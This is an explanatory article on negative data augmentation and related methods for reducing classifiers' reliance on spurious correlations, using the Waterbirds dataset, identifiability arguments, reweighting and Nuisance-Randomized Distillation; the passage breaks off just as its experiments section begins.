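# Negative data augmentation against spurious correlations: using corrupted inputs to remove nuisance variation

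## Spurious correlations, nuisances and the idea of a negative example

Negative data augmentation is a machine-learning technique for exposing and then reducing a model's reliance on misleading parts of its input. It addresses spurious correlations, which are relations between the input and what the model should predict that hold in the training data but can change elsewhere. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass and penguins mostly on snow, so a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) can tell them apart fairly well from the ground alone. It will then misclassify a cow on a beach. The same problem is harder to see in medical images. Only some X-ray scanners show the air in the lungs as white. If a hospital with these scanners also sees more of the sick patients, the shade of the lungs predicts the diagnosis.

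Data augmentation usually means adding altered copies of the training inputs, such as mirror images, that still contain the object of interest. Negative data augmentation deliberately destroys the object and keeps the rest of the input. If a model can still predict the label from what remains, it must be using something other than the object.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on this problem uses one artificial dataset, Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from one collection and pasted each onto a water scene (ocean or lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Seabirds such as gulls and terns, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, count as waterbirds, and all other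 species count as landbirds.

In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background carries no information about the kind of bird.

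A second version comes from Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They divided the images differently because they did not want to assume that model builders would have balanced validation data. Their training set has 90% of the birds on the matching background, and their test set has 90% on the wrong one. This test is harsher because a model that used only the background would score 10% on it, compared with 50% on the balanced test set.

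| | 95% version | 90% version |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 4,795 | 3,510 |
| Waterbirds among them | 23% | 50% |
| Birds on the matching background, training | 95% | 90% |
| Birds on the matching background, test | 50% | 10% |
| Validation data | balanced, like the test set | same pairing as training |
| Usual measure | worst-group accuracy | accuracy on the flipped test set |

The dataset's labels contain a few mistakes. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds, although none is a seabird or a waterfowl. Three mislabeled species out of 200 should not affect comparisons between methods.

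### Labels, semantic features and nuisances

In Waterbirds, the input, x, is a photograph, and the label to predict, y, is "waterbird" or "landbird". *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) divides the contents of the photograph into two parts. Semantic features, x*, such as wing shape and webbed feet, have the same relation to the label in every setting. A nuisance, z, is a feature whose relation to the label differs between settings, which here is the background. A nuisance need not be noise or clutter. The background may predict the label very well within one dataset, but it is still a nuisance because another dataset may pair birds and backgrounds differently.

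A neural network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, called the representation r(x), and its last layer computes the prediction from that list. If a network ignores the background, its representation contains no usable information about the background, or at least its last layer gives that information no weight.

To say precisely what may change between settings, Puli, Joshi and colleagues define a nuisance-varying family, a set of probability distributions that share everything except the relation between nuisance and label. Each member, indexed by D, has the form

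p_D(y, z, x*, x) = p(y, x*) p_D(z | y) p(x | z, x*)

The factor p(y, x*) describes how common waterbirds and landbirds are and what each kind looks like. The factor p(x | z, x*) describes how a bird and a background combine into a photograph, which in this dataset means cutting and pasting. Neither depends on D, so both are the same across the family. Only p_D(z | y), the probability of each background given the kind of bird, varies. For a waterbird, the probability of a water background is 0.95 in the original training set and 0.5 in the original test set. In the other version, it is 0.9 in the training set and 0.1 in the test set.

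The definition makes two assumptions. The semantic features must be recoverable from the photograph, though nobody has to know how to compute them. And the semantic features and nuisances together must account for everything the photograph reveals about the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues used an earlier form of the family that omitted x* and wrote the last factor as p(x | z, y). The later form is more useful here because we need a symbol for the semantic features to describe a method that destroys them. The family is also narrow. It doesn't cover a new species, a blurrier camera or a region with more waterbirds, because each would change a factor that the definition holds fixed.

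### Why ordinary training uses the background

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), finds the model parameters with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM doesn't penalize a model for using the background, which helps predict the labels in the training data.

Under this factorization, the background does not depend on what the particular bird looks like once the label is given, so the evidence from the bird and the evidence from the background multiply. If both kinds of bird are equally common and 90% of each appear on the matching background, a water background multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 0.9/0.1, or nine, and a forest divides them by nine. If a duck in an awkward pose has visible features that favour "waterbird" by three to one, and its image is pasted onto a forest, the best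 possible predictor for the training distribution gives odds of 3 × 1/9, or one to three, and answers "landbird". In the flipped test set, a forest multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by nine, so the correct odds are 3 × 9, or 27 to one. The predictor gets this image wrong because it uses a value of p_D(z | y) that held in training but no longer holds.

A classifier can still fail because of the background even when the bird is always clear enough to identify. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simplified linear classifier with a reliable feature of size a and a shortcut of size b, both of which always agree with the label in training. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves towards the classifier that separates the two classes by the widest margin, which weights each feature by its size. When the shortcut flips, the score in favour of the right answer is proportional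 to a² − b². The classifier therefore fails whenever the shortcut is at least as large as the reliable feature, even though the reliable feature alone would have been enough to classify the input correctly. Deep networks are more complex than this two-feature model, but the shortcut may also be large in photographs, where the background fills most of the image.

Average accuracy, the share of correct predictions over a whole test set, can be high even when a model relies on a spurious correlation. Researchers therefore also measure accuracy separately for each combination of label and nuisance, of which Waterbirds has four. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each test group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that data, so a model that misclassified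 all of them and nothing else would have an average accuracy of about 98.8% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Their results for ordinary training are close to that picture. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its accuracy averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% in its worst group. After a single pass through the training data, the same kind of network averaged 93.8%, with 6.7% in its worst group. Plausibly, the network learns the background first and later fits the exceptions partly by memorizing them, which helps little with new exceptions.

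These baselines depend on the training recipe. Puli, Joshi and colleagues report 72.0% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, while Roder and Schweighofer report 74.9%, so an improvement is meaningful only relative to the baseline from the same experiment. Roder and Schweighofer also removed the two rare groups from the training set, leaving no examples that break the pairing, and worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%.

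On the flipped version, Puli, Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary model had 91% accuracy on held-out images that paired birds and backgrounds as in training, and 66% on the test set. A model trained on data with no link between bird and background reached 90% on the same test set, so the birds themselves are not too hard to classify. The ordinary model did not rely on the background alone, since its test accuracy would then have been near 10%.

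Large general-purpose models have not eliminated the problem. Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to ignore the background. Without any training on Waterbirds, it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% in its worst group. Specialized methods now do much better. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90% even when every training bird appears on its matching background. Waterbirds is therefore no longer a hard benchmark, but it remains a useful example because its makers know exactly which feature is the nuisance and how often it misleads.

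### Three ways to alter one photograph

Take a photograph of a mallard on a lake, with the label "waterbird".

Positive augmentation changes the nuisance and keeps the label. For example, a mallard cut out and pasted into a forest is still a waterbird. With enough such pictures, the background no longer predicts the label. Roder and Schweighofer automate this by using one network to find the bird and another to fill the hole it leaves, then recombining birds and backgrounds at random. The approach requires knowing that the background is the source of the spurious correlation.

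Counterfactual augmentation changes the semantic features and the label while keeping everything else the same. For example, it replaces the mallard with a bunting of similar size, in the same spot on the same lake, and changes the label to "landbird". Training on both images can help a model learn that the label depends on the bird. Such pairs are hard to produce, and several research groups have relied on people to make them. Puli, Joshi and colleagues note that creating a dog that looks like one specific cat is much harder than blanking out the cat.

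Given a photograph of a mallard on a lake, negative augmentation blanks out the bird, or cuts the photograph into small squares and shuffles them. Either change removes the bird's shape but keeps the lake's colours and textures, so the altered picture is no longer an example of a waterbird or a landbird.

The name "negative data augmentation" comes from Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Data Augmentation*. They wanted to improve image generators and representations learned without labels, and were not working on spurious correlations. In their account, positive examples show how to solve a task, while negative examples show how *not* to and must lie outside the range of real data. Pure random noise meets that condition, but they expected it to help little. Useful negatives keep the local detail of real images but break the overall structure.

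In one of their experiments, the effect of a transformation depended heavily on whether the transformed images were presented as real or as fake. They trained an image generator on small photographs and scored it by a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Without augmentation, the score was 18.64. Presenting shuffled images as real raised it to 98.09, while presenting them as fakes to avoid lowered it to 12.61. With mirror images, the score was 16.65 when they were presented as real and 124.32 when presented as fakes. A mirrored photograph still looks real, so teaching the generator to avoid it makes its images worse.

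Negative examples help with spurious correlations because they can show that a classifier is able to predict the label from nuisances alone. If someone scrambles every training photograph until nothing of the bird is left, they can train a new classifier on the scrambled pictures with their original labels. The argument assumes that only semantic features and nuisances carry information about the label. Scrambling removes the semantic features, so if the classifier beats chance, its predictions come from the nuisance. Nobody has to name the nuisance or record it for each image. Chance here is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which is 50% in the 90% version but 77% in the original training set, where landbirds are the majority.

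The inference depends on how well the scrambling removes the features of the object itself. Even if no person could recognize a bird in a scrambled picture, one of the squares may still contain a small beak that a classifier can learn from. Failure to beat chance also does not prove that the data are free of nuisances, since a corruption that replaced every pixel with noise would remove the lake along with the mallard.

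Researchers use such examples in two ways. Puli, Joshi and colleagues train a biased model on them that is meant to predict the label from the nuisance alone. They then use its predictions to guide a second model, for instance by giving more weight to training images whose background suggests the wrong label. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train the classifier itself on the corrupted images and penalize it for treating them like the originals.

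## Deciding what outside knowledge to use

Labelled examples from a single setting are not enough to identify nuisance features, because they cannot show which features relate differently to the label in other settings. Building a robust classifier therefore requires outside knowledge, and the choice of method depends largely on what knowledge is available.

### Why the training data are not enough

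Puli, Joshi and colleagues prove this with an example that can be checked by hand. A classifier uses two features to sort objects into two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The proof leaves the features abstract, but it is easier to follow if they are shape and colour. Each feature is either +1 or −1. In the training data, each equals the label 90% of the time, and the two are independent given the label.

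Two nuisance-varying families fit these data. In the "shape family", shape is the semantic feature and matches the label 90% of the time in every setting, while colour is the nuisance and matches the label with a probability ρ that can be anything from 0 to 1. In the "colour family", the two features swap roles. When ρ is 0.9, both families give the same distribution: shape and colour both match the label in 81% of cases, only shape matches in 9%, only colour in 9%, and neither in 1%. We therefore could not tell which family the training data came from, even with an unlimited amount from this distribution.

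Next, we find the predictors that work throughout the shape family. Four possible inputs with two possible answers each give 16 predictors. We only need to test them at the two extremes, where colour is always the opposite of the label (ρ = 0) or always equal to it (ρ = 1).

At these extremes, the right answer to any input when ρ = 0 is the wrong answer when ρ = 1. Take an input whose shape and colour differ. Answering with the shape is right when ρ = 0, where this input makes up 45% of the data. Giving the opposite answer is right when ρ = 1, where the input makes up only 5%. For an input whose shape and colour are the same, answering with the shape earns 45% when ρ = 1, and the opposite answer earns 5% when ρ = 0. Adding up the four inputs gives every predictor's accuracy:

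| Predictor's answer | Number of predictors | Accuracy, ρ = 0 | Accuracy, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| The shape, except on one input where shape and colour are the same | 2 | 95% | 45% |
| The shape, except on one input where they differ | 2 | 45% | 95% |
| Constant, or based only on whether shape and colour are the same | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| The colour | 1 | 0% | 100% |
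| The opposite of the colour | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| The opposite of the shape | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| The opposite of the shape, except on one input where they differ | 2 | 55% | 5% |
| The opposite of the shape, except on one input where they are the same | 2 | 5% | 55% |

Only the predictor that answers with the shape beats chance at both extremes. It scores 90% on every member of the shape family because it ignores colour. But the colour family has a member in which shape is always the opposite of the label, where it scores 0%.

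Each family has a predictor that scores 90% on all its members, but a learning algorithm therefore can't determine which one to return from the training distribution the families share. If it returns the shape predictor, it fails in the colour family. If it returns any other predictor, its accuracy is 50% or lower on at least one member of the shape family.

Alavi considers only the cases where the semantic feature is right and the nuisance is wrong. In the shape family, these are objects whose shape matches the label and whose colour does not. In the colour family, they are the same objects with the opposite labels. Any classifier's accuracies on the two groups therefore add up to 100%, even if one feature predicts the training labels much better than the other.

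Real data also give little reason to trust predictive strength as a guide. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions, superficial visual features carried about as much information about the label as facial expressions did.

The theorem shows that every algorithm fails on some family, but a given algorithm may still work on Waterbirds. An algorithm that always preferred shape to colour would do well on many object-recognition tasks, but that preference is outside knowledge built into the algorithm. The failure in the proof also requires a drastic shift. If colour's agreement with the label fell only from 90% to 80%, a classifier using colour alone would still be right 80% of the time.

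### Nuisance labels

The most direct form of outside knowledge is a record of the nuisance for each training example, such as "water" or "land" for each Waterbirds photograph. Developers can then train a biased model on the nuisance itself, or use group methods, which try to raise accuracy on the worst combination of label and nuisance. This is realistic when someone already suspects the nuisance and the records include it, as when a hospital logs which scanner took each X-ray.

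Otherwise people have to find the nuisance and label it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that such labels are rarely available and that labelling by hand quickly becomes infeasible as datasets grow. It also tested SpRAy, a method for finding groups automatically, and the quality of the resulting labels varied across datasets. However, even a few labels may help considerably. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when about 60 reference images guide the weighting of the training data, compared with 90.9% for the full reference set.

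The main danger is an incomplete list of nuisances. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds in which both the background and a watermark were correlated with the label, and corrected for them by editing the images. Correcting only for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where the watermark alone was misleading, because the background had been helping the classifier get those images right. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and correcting for both nuisances brought it to 98.2%.

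### Data from several settings

Researchers don't have to name the nuisance if the data come from several settings in which its relation to the label differs. In the example above, a second dataset where colour matched the label 70% of the time and shape still matched it 90% of the time would show that colour was the nuisance. Invariant risk minimization uses this kind of knowledge to look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across settings.

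The data must also show which setting each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that merging the settings without this record makes it impossible again to tell stable features from spurious ones. In its example, shape matches the label in 75% of the merged data and colour in 85%. The same merged data could arise in two ways. Shape might be stable while colour's agreement is 80% in one setting and 90% in the other, or colour might be stable while shape's agreement is 80% in one and 70% in the other. *ZIN* proposes inferring the settings from the time or place of each observation, which is often easy to obtain. This helps only if the nuisance's relation to the label varies with time or place.

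*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear model in which settings differ only in how the nuisances depend on the label. If that dependence is the same in every setting, no amount of data identifies the stable features. The paper's general guarantee requires at least one more setting than there are nuisance dimensions (17 settings for 16 dimensions), although fewer can be enough when the nuisances vary in a simpler way. The data needed grow with the inverse square of the difference between settings, so halving the difference quadruples the amount. Zhou and colleagues also construct problems where the data are sufficient but, under an assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can find the stable features.

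If the settings do not differ in how a nuisance relates to the label, the nuisance will look stable and the classifier will keep using it. Conversely, if two hospitals diagnose the same disease by different criteria, the semantic features will seem unstable, and a method that requires stability may discard them.

### Assuming that ordinary training finds the nuisance

The option that needs the least outside knowledge is to assume that an ordinary model relies on the nuisance. The examples it gets wrong then tend to be those where the nuisance is misleading. Just Train Twice gives those examples more weight when it trains a second model.

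Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out how informative the mistakes are. Let ρ again be the share of training examples in which nuisance and label agree, and suppose the model's prediction follows the nuisance except in a fraction ε of cases. The share of its mistakes that come from examples breaking the pairing is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

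With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, although such examples make up only 5% of the data. It falls to 17% with ε = 0.2 and to 5% with ε = 0.5. That last figure equals their share of the data, so the mistakes then provide no information about the nuisance.

The assumption is most plausible when the nuisance is easier to learn than the semantic features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives theoretical support for this in a simplified model, where the network learns spurious features faster early in training. But there is no general rule that easy features are spurious. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with two datasets of coloured handwritten digits. In one, the digit's shape had the stable relation to the label and colour was the nuisance. In the other, colour was stable and shape was the nuisance. They compared ordinary training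 with invariant risk minimization, which had the setting labels, and with EIIL, which uses an ordinary model to guess the settings:

| Test accuracy | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, settings guessed from an ordinary model | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, settings known | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL did much better than ordinary training when the ordinary model relied on the nuisance. But when the ordinary model relied on the stable feature, EIIL made the model rely on it less. Training with known settings worked in both cases.

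Garg and colleagues report a milder failure on a digit task where the digit 8 is rare in training. Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, slightly below the 93.9% of ordinary training.

Using this assumption also requires deciding when to stop training, because a network that trains for long enough may make no mistakes on its training data. Puli, Joshi and colleagues point out that Just Train Twice needs group labels to tune the stopping point and the size of the extra weight.

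### Knowing what the semantic features are like

Negative augmentation relies on knowledge about the semantic features. In the shape-and-colour example, knowing that shape is semantic is enough. Blanking out the shape leaves only the colour, which still predicts the label 90% of the time and so must be a nuisance.

People often have this knowledge even when they don't know the nuisance. A radiologist who wants to detect an enlarged heart knows where the heart is in an X-ray, even without knowing how the scanners differ. Someone building a bird classifier may know that a bird's shape depends on how the parts of the image fit together. One such fact can apply to a whole dataset, so nobody has to label individual images.

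If the outside knowledge is wrong, the corruption will be unsuitable and the final model will perform worse. The model may learn to ignore useful evidence if semantic features survive the corruption, and it won't be corrected for any nuisance that the corruption destroys. For example, suppose dogs appear more often beside cows than beside penguins. Shuffling small squares of the image would destroy the dog's shape along with the cow's, so the final model could still use the dog to identify cows.

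In practice, knowing the semantic features has not entirely replaced knowing the nuisance. When Puli, Joshi and colleagues combined corruptions with Just Train Twice, they still used group labels in the validation data to choose settings such as the size of the squares, though they did not need such labels in the training data.

### Recent methods that work without group labels

Several recent methods identify groups or reduce spurious correlations without labels for groups or settings. They do not contradict the theorem, because each uses outside knowledge in a less visible form.

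Sometimes the outside knowledge is an assumption about how strong the nuisance is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, model an input as a semantic feature of size 1 that always matches the label, a nuisance of size B that matches it with probability ρ, and random noise. They prove that if (2ρ − 1)B² is greater than 1, the examples whose nuisance doesn't match the label lie closer to the average of the wrong class than to that of their own. A program can therefore find these examples without nuisance labels. When ρ is 0.95, the nuisance only has to be about 5% larger than the semantic feature. But the result depends on the semantic feature always matching the label. If the larger feature were semantic and some labels were wrong, the same procedure could treat the mislabelled examples as a minority group and remove the semantic feature.

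Validation data can also supply the missing knowledge. The method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without any group labels in training or model selection. But it used the standard balanced validation set, and that balance is information about the nuisance that a new application may not have. Published comparisons can use even more outside knowledge. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose the final version of every method by its worst-group accuracy, including methods that train without group labels.

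Pretrained models are a newer source of outside knowledge. Alavi's system compares images that a classifier gets wrong with images it classifies confidently, using descriptions from a vision-language model. A language model then judges what is semantic by discarding differences that concern the object itself. In experiments on Waterbirds, finding the nuisance was easier than editing it well. Without group labels, the system reached 93.5% worst-group accuracy when it could choose from exact edits that were already available, but 80.0% when it had to generate its own. Ordinary training reached 74.1%.

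### Matching the method to the knowledge

A project can combine several kinds of knowledge, for instance by training with a semantic corruption and tuning on a small validation set with nuisance labels.

| Available knowledge | Method to consider | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The nuisance, recorded for each training example | Group methods, or a biased model trained on the nuisance | Whether there are other nuisances |
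| The nuisance, recorded only for a small validation set | Just Train Twice or a semantic corruption, tuned on that set | Whether the set includes enough of the rare combinations |
| The setting of each example | Invariant risk minimization | Whether the nuisance's relation to the label differs between settings while the semantic relation stays the same |
| The time or place of each example | Inferring the settings, then penalizing unstable features | Whether the nuisance's relation to the label varies with time or place |
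| Good reason to think the nuisance is easier to learn | Just Train Twice | Whether the ordinary model's mistakes are mostly examples that break the pairing |
| The position or form of the semantic features | A biased model trained on a semantic corruption | Whether the corruption removes the semantic features and keeps the likely nuisances |
| None of these | No method with a general guarantee | Which of the above would be cheapest to obtain |

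## What an adjusted model should compute

Even when developers have recorded the nuisance for every training example, they need to specify precisely what the classifier should do with it. "Ignore the background" is too vague, because a network can compute features that depend on both the bird and the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues worked out an answer in a paper released in 2021 and published in 2022 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They start from a distribution in which the nuisance carries no information about the label, then ask which representations are safe to use when it does.

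### Breaking the link between label and nuisance

The nuisance-randomized distribution, written p_⊥, makes the label and the nuisance independent and leaves everything else as in training:

p_⊥(y, z, x*, x) = p(y, x*) p(z) p(x | z, x*)

The only change is that p(z), the overall frequency of each nuisance value in the training data, replaces p(z | y). In Waterbirds, p_⊥ has the same share of water scenes as the training set, but those scenes are equally common behind both kinds of bird.

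Developers don't need new photographs to work with this distribution. Dividing p_⊥ by the training distribution cancels every factor except p(z)/p(z | y), and Bayes' rule gives a second form of the same ratio:

w(y, z) = p(z) / p(z | y) = p(y) / p(y | z)

Weighting each training example by w makes averages over the training data estimate averages under p_⊥. The weight is large when the example's label is unlikely given its nuisance. The second form of w is usually easier to compute because it needs only a classifier that predicts the label from the nuisance, whereas the first needs a probability model of the nuisance itself, which could be a whole strip of pixels.

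Take 100 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, with 90% of each kind on the matching background:

| | Images | p(y) | p(y \| z) | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 25 |
| Waterbird on land | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbird on water | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbird on land | 45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 25 |

After weighting, a water background is as common among landbirds as among waterbirds, so it no longer helps to predict the label. But the sample still has only five waterbirds on land. The effective sample size, a standard measure equal to the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 36 here. Estimates from the 100 weighted images are therefore about as noisy as estimates from 36 equally weighted ones.

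The four weighted counts are equal only because this example has equal numbers of each bird and each background. In the original Waterbirds training set, the formula gives a weight of about 14.7 to each of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.27 to each waterbird on water, so the weighted counts are 825 on land and 288 on water. After weighting, land makes up 74% of the scenes for each kind of bird, the same share as in the whole training set before weighting.

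Weighting cannot help if a combination never occurs in training, because there are no examples to weight. In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026) therefore assume that every combination has a positive probability in training, and also that the recorded attributes account for all of the bias. They apply the same weight to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. To fine-tune an existing model, they set a new training target for each example. The target starts at the old model's estimate of the noise and moves towards the true noise by a step size multiplied by the weight. They prove that the ideal update cannot increase the average error under the target distribution if the step size times the largest weight is below 2. With a largest weight of 5, as in the table above,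 this guarantee holds for step sizes below 0.4.

### When the input mixes label and nuisance

If a photograph shows both the bird and the background clearly, weighting is enough in principle. Under p_⊥, the background adds no information about the label once the bird is known, so the best prediction from the whole photograph is the same as the best prediction from the bird alone. The duck pasted onto a forest now gets odds of three to one in favour of "waterbird", so the classifier labels it correctly.

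Some inputs mix the nuisance with the signal. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025) gives the example of age, which is a common nuisance when doctors predict the course of a disease but is also biologically relevant. A measurement may then reflect both the disease and the patient's age, so that neither can be determined exactly from it.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues study this problem with an artificial example. The label y is 0 or 1, equally often. The nuisance z is a random number with variance 1, whose mean is a when y = 1 and −a when y = 0. The classifier sees two features:

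x1 = y − z + noise with variance 9

x2 = y + z + noise with variance 0.01

In training, a is 0.5, so a high z suggests y = 1. In the test data, a is −0.9, so a high z suggests y = 0. For linear classifiers fitted by least squares to unlimited data, the accuracies work out as follows:

| Rule for answering y = 1 | Training data | Label and nuisance independent | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: x1 + 10·x2 > 5.5 | 85% | 70% | 39% |
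| Weighted training: x1 + 4.6·x2 > 2.8 | 84% | 71% | 46% |
| Sum of the features: x1 + x2 > 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Weighting gives the best accuracy when label and nuisance are independent, but the weighted classifier does worse than chance on the test data. Once z is independent of y, it acts like noise in x2, with a variance of 1.25. That is much less than the noise in x1, so the classifier relies mainly on x2. In the test data, however, x2 averages 0.1 when y is 1 and 0.9 when y is 0, the reverse of the relationship the classifier learned.

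Adding the two features cancels the nuisance and leaves 2y plus noise, so the sum has the same relation to the label whatever the value of a. But this rule is 63% accurate on the training distribution, about 20 points below the other two rules, which benefit from the nuisance there.

### Uncorrelating representations

What makes the sum safe is a property that can be stated for any network. A representation r(x) is uncorrelating if label and nuisance stay independent under p_⊥ once r(x) is known:

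p_⊥(y | r(x), z) = p_⊥(y | r(x))

Once r(x) is known, the nuisance then gives no further information about the label. The raw input in the example above lacks this property. If x2 is 1.2, the label could be 1 with z near 0.2, or 0 with z near 1.2, and knowing z would identify the label. The sum has the property because it does not contain z.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues prove that, on any member of the nuisance-varying family, predictions from an uncorrelating representation never do worse than ignoring the input and always giving each label its overall frequency. They measure performance by the average log probability the model gives to the correct label, so the improvement over ignoring the input is the average of log[p_⊥(y | r)/p(y)] over the test distribution.

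The proof takes two steps. Because r is uncorrelating, p_⊥(y | r, z) can replace p_⊥(y | r) in this expression. Bayes' rule then turns the ratio into p(r | y, z)/p_⊥(r | z), which gives

improvement on D = average, over pairs (y, z) from p_D, of KL[p(r | y, z) ‖ p_⊥(r | z)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. Each pair of label and nuisance therefore contributes zero or more to the average, and the setting D determines only how often each pair occurs, so the average cannot be negative in any setting. This guarantee applies to log probability, so it does not always rule out accuracy below chance.

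An uncorrelating representation is not necessarily useful, since even a constant is uncorrelating and it contains no information. Suppose that some uncorrelating representation r* is so complete that, once r* and the nuisance are known, no other uncorrelating representation adds anything about the label. A second theorem shows that r* is then the best uncorrelating representation on every member of the family. As in the earlier argument, the advantage of r* over any other uncorrelating representation is an average of KL divergences, one for each pair (y, z), and D affects only how often the pairs occur.

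The same r* has the highest mutual information with the label under p_⊥, where mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if they are independent. Developers can therefore search for r* with weighted training data, without knowing the test data. But the theorem assumes that such an r* exists, and it compares r* only with other uncorrelating representations. If the relation between background and bird in the training data still holds in deployment, a classifier that uses it may do better than one based on r*.

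### Nuisance-Randomized Distillation

Puli, Zhang and colleagues built a training method, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), on these theorems. It first approximates p_⊥ and then learns a representation that is informative about the label but not about the nuisance.

The first step has two versions. The reweighting version trains a model to predict the label from the nuisance and uses it to compute the weights. The generative version trains a model to produce an input from a label and a nuisance, then draws labels and nuisances independently and generates an input for each pair. The generative version can produce many different waterbirds on land, while the reweighting version can only give more weight to the few already in the data.

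The reweighting version needs cross-fitting, which means dividing the data into several parts and computing the weights for each part with a model trained only on the others. McConnell uses five parts. Without cross-fitting, a flexible model may memorize its training labels and give each one a probability near 1. In a balanced dataset, every weight would then be about 0.5, and the weighting would correct nothing. When the nuisance takes only two values, such as water or land, simple counts are enough to compute the weights.

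In the second step, the method chooses the representation and the classifier on top of it to maximize

average log p(y | r(x)) − λ I_⊥(r(x), y ; z)

Both terms are computed under p_⊥. The first rewards good predictions. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes mutual information between the nuisance and the pair of representation and label.

The definition of an uncorrelating representation suggests a different penalty, the information between label and nuisance once the representation is known, I_⊥(y ; z | r(x)). McConnell explains why this is not enough. A representation that simply copies the nuisance makes it zero, since learning the nuisance a second time adds nothing. A network could therefore reduce the penalty by encoding the background more completely. The joint penalty closes this loophole, because it is the sum of two parts:

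I_⊥(r(x), y ; z) = I_⊥(r(x) ; z) + I_⊥(y ; z | r(x))

If the representation is a copy of the nuisance, the second part is zero but the first is large. When both parts are zero, the representation is uncorrelating and contains no information about the nuisance.

Joint independence also implies that, within each kind of bird, the representation has the same distribution on every background. A classifier that uses only this representation then has the same accuracy on every member of the family, as the sum of the two features did. However, the condition can exclude harmless information. If birds are harder to see in a dark forest than on a bright lake, the evidence about the bird is weaker in the forest. The joint penalty discourages that difference, even though using it would not make the classifier depend on which background usually goes with which bird.

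The method requires independence under p_⊥, not in the original training data, where requiring it could remove useful information. *Robust Anomaly Detection for Particle Physics Using Multi-Background Representation Learning* (Gandrakota, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions. The goal is to detect unusual jets without relying on a jet's mass, because physicists look for new particles as bumps in the distribution of mass, and a detector that responds to mass could create a false bump. But mass is correlated with the type of jet in the training data, so requiring independence there would remove information that distinguishes the types. Similarly, a representation that identified waterbirds perfectly would predict the background of 90% of the images in the flipped version's training set, so requiring independence there would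 rule it out.

Computing the penalty requires another network, the critic. Gandrakota and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Take a batch of examples, each with its representation, label and nuisance, and weight them to approximate p_⊥.
2. Make a second batch by shuffling the nuisances among the examples, which breaks any link with the representations and labels.
3. Train the critic to tell the original combinations from the shuffled ones.
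4. Estimate the mutual information as the average of log[c/(1 − c)] over the original combinations, where c is the critic's probability that a combination is original.
5. Update the representation and the classifier, then return to the critic, because its task has changed.

If the representation and label contain no information about the nuisance, the critic's best output is c = 0.5, and the estimate is zero. But a poorly trained critic may also output 0.5 when they contain a lot of information about it, so the critic needs frequent training. McConnell updates it eight times for each update of the main model.

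### Experiments with known nuisances

Puli, Zhang and colleagues tested NuRD in 2021 and 2022 on four tasks where the relation between label and nuisance reverses from training to testing. Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy on each task.

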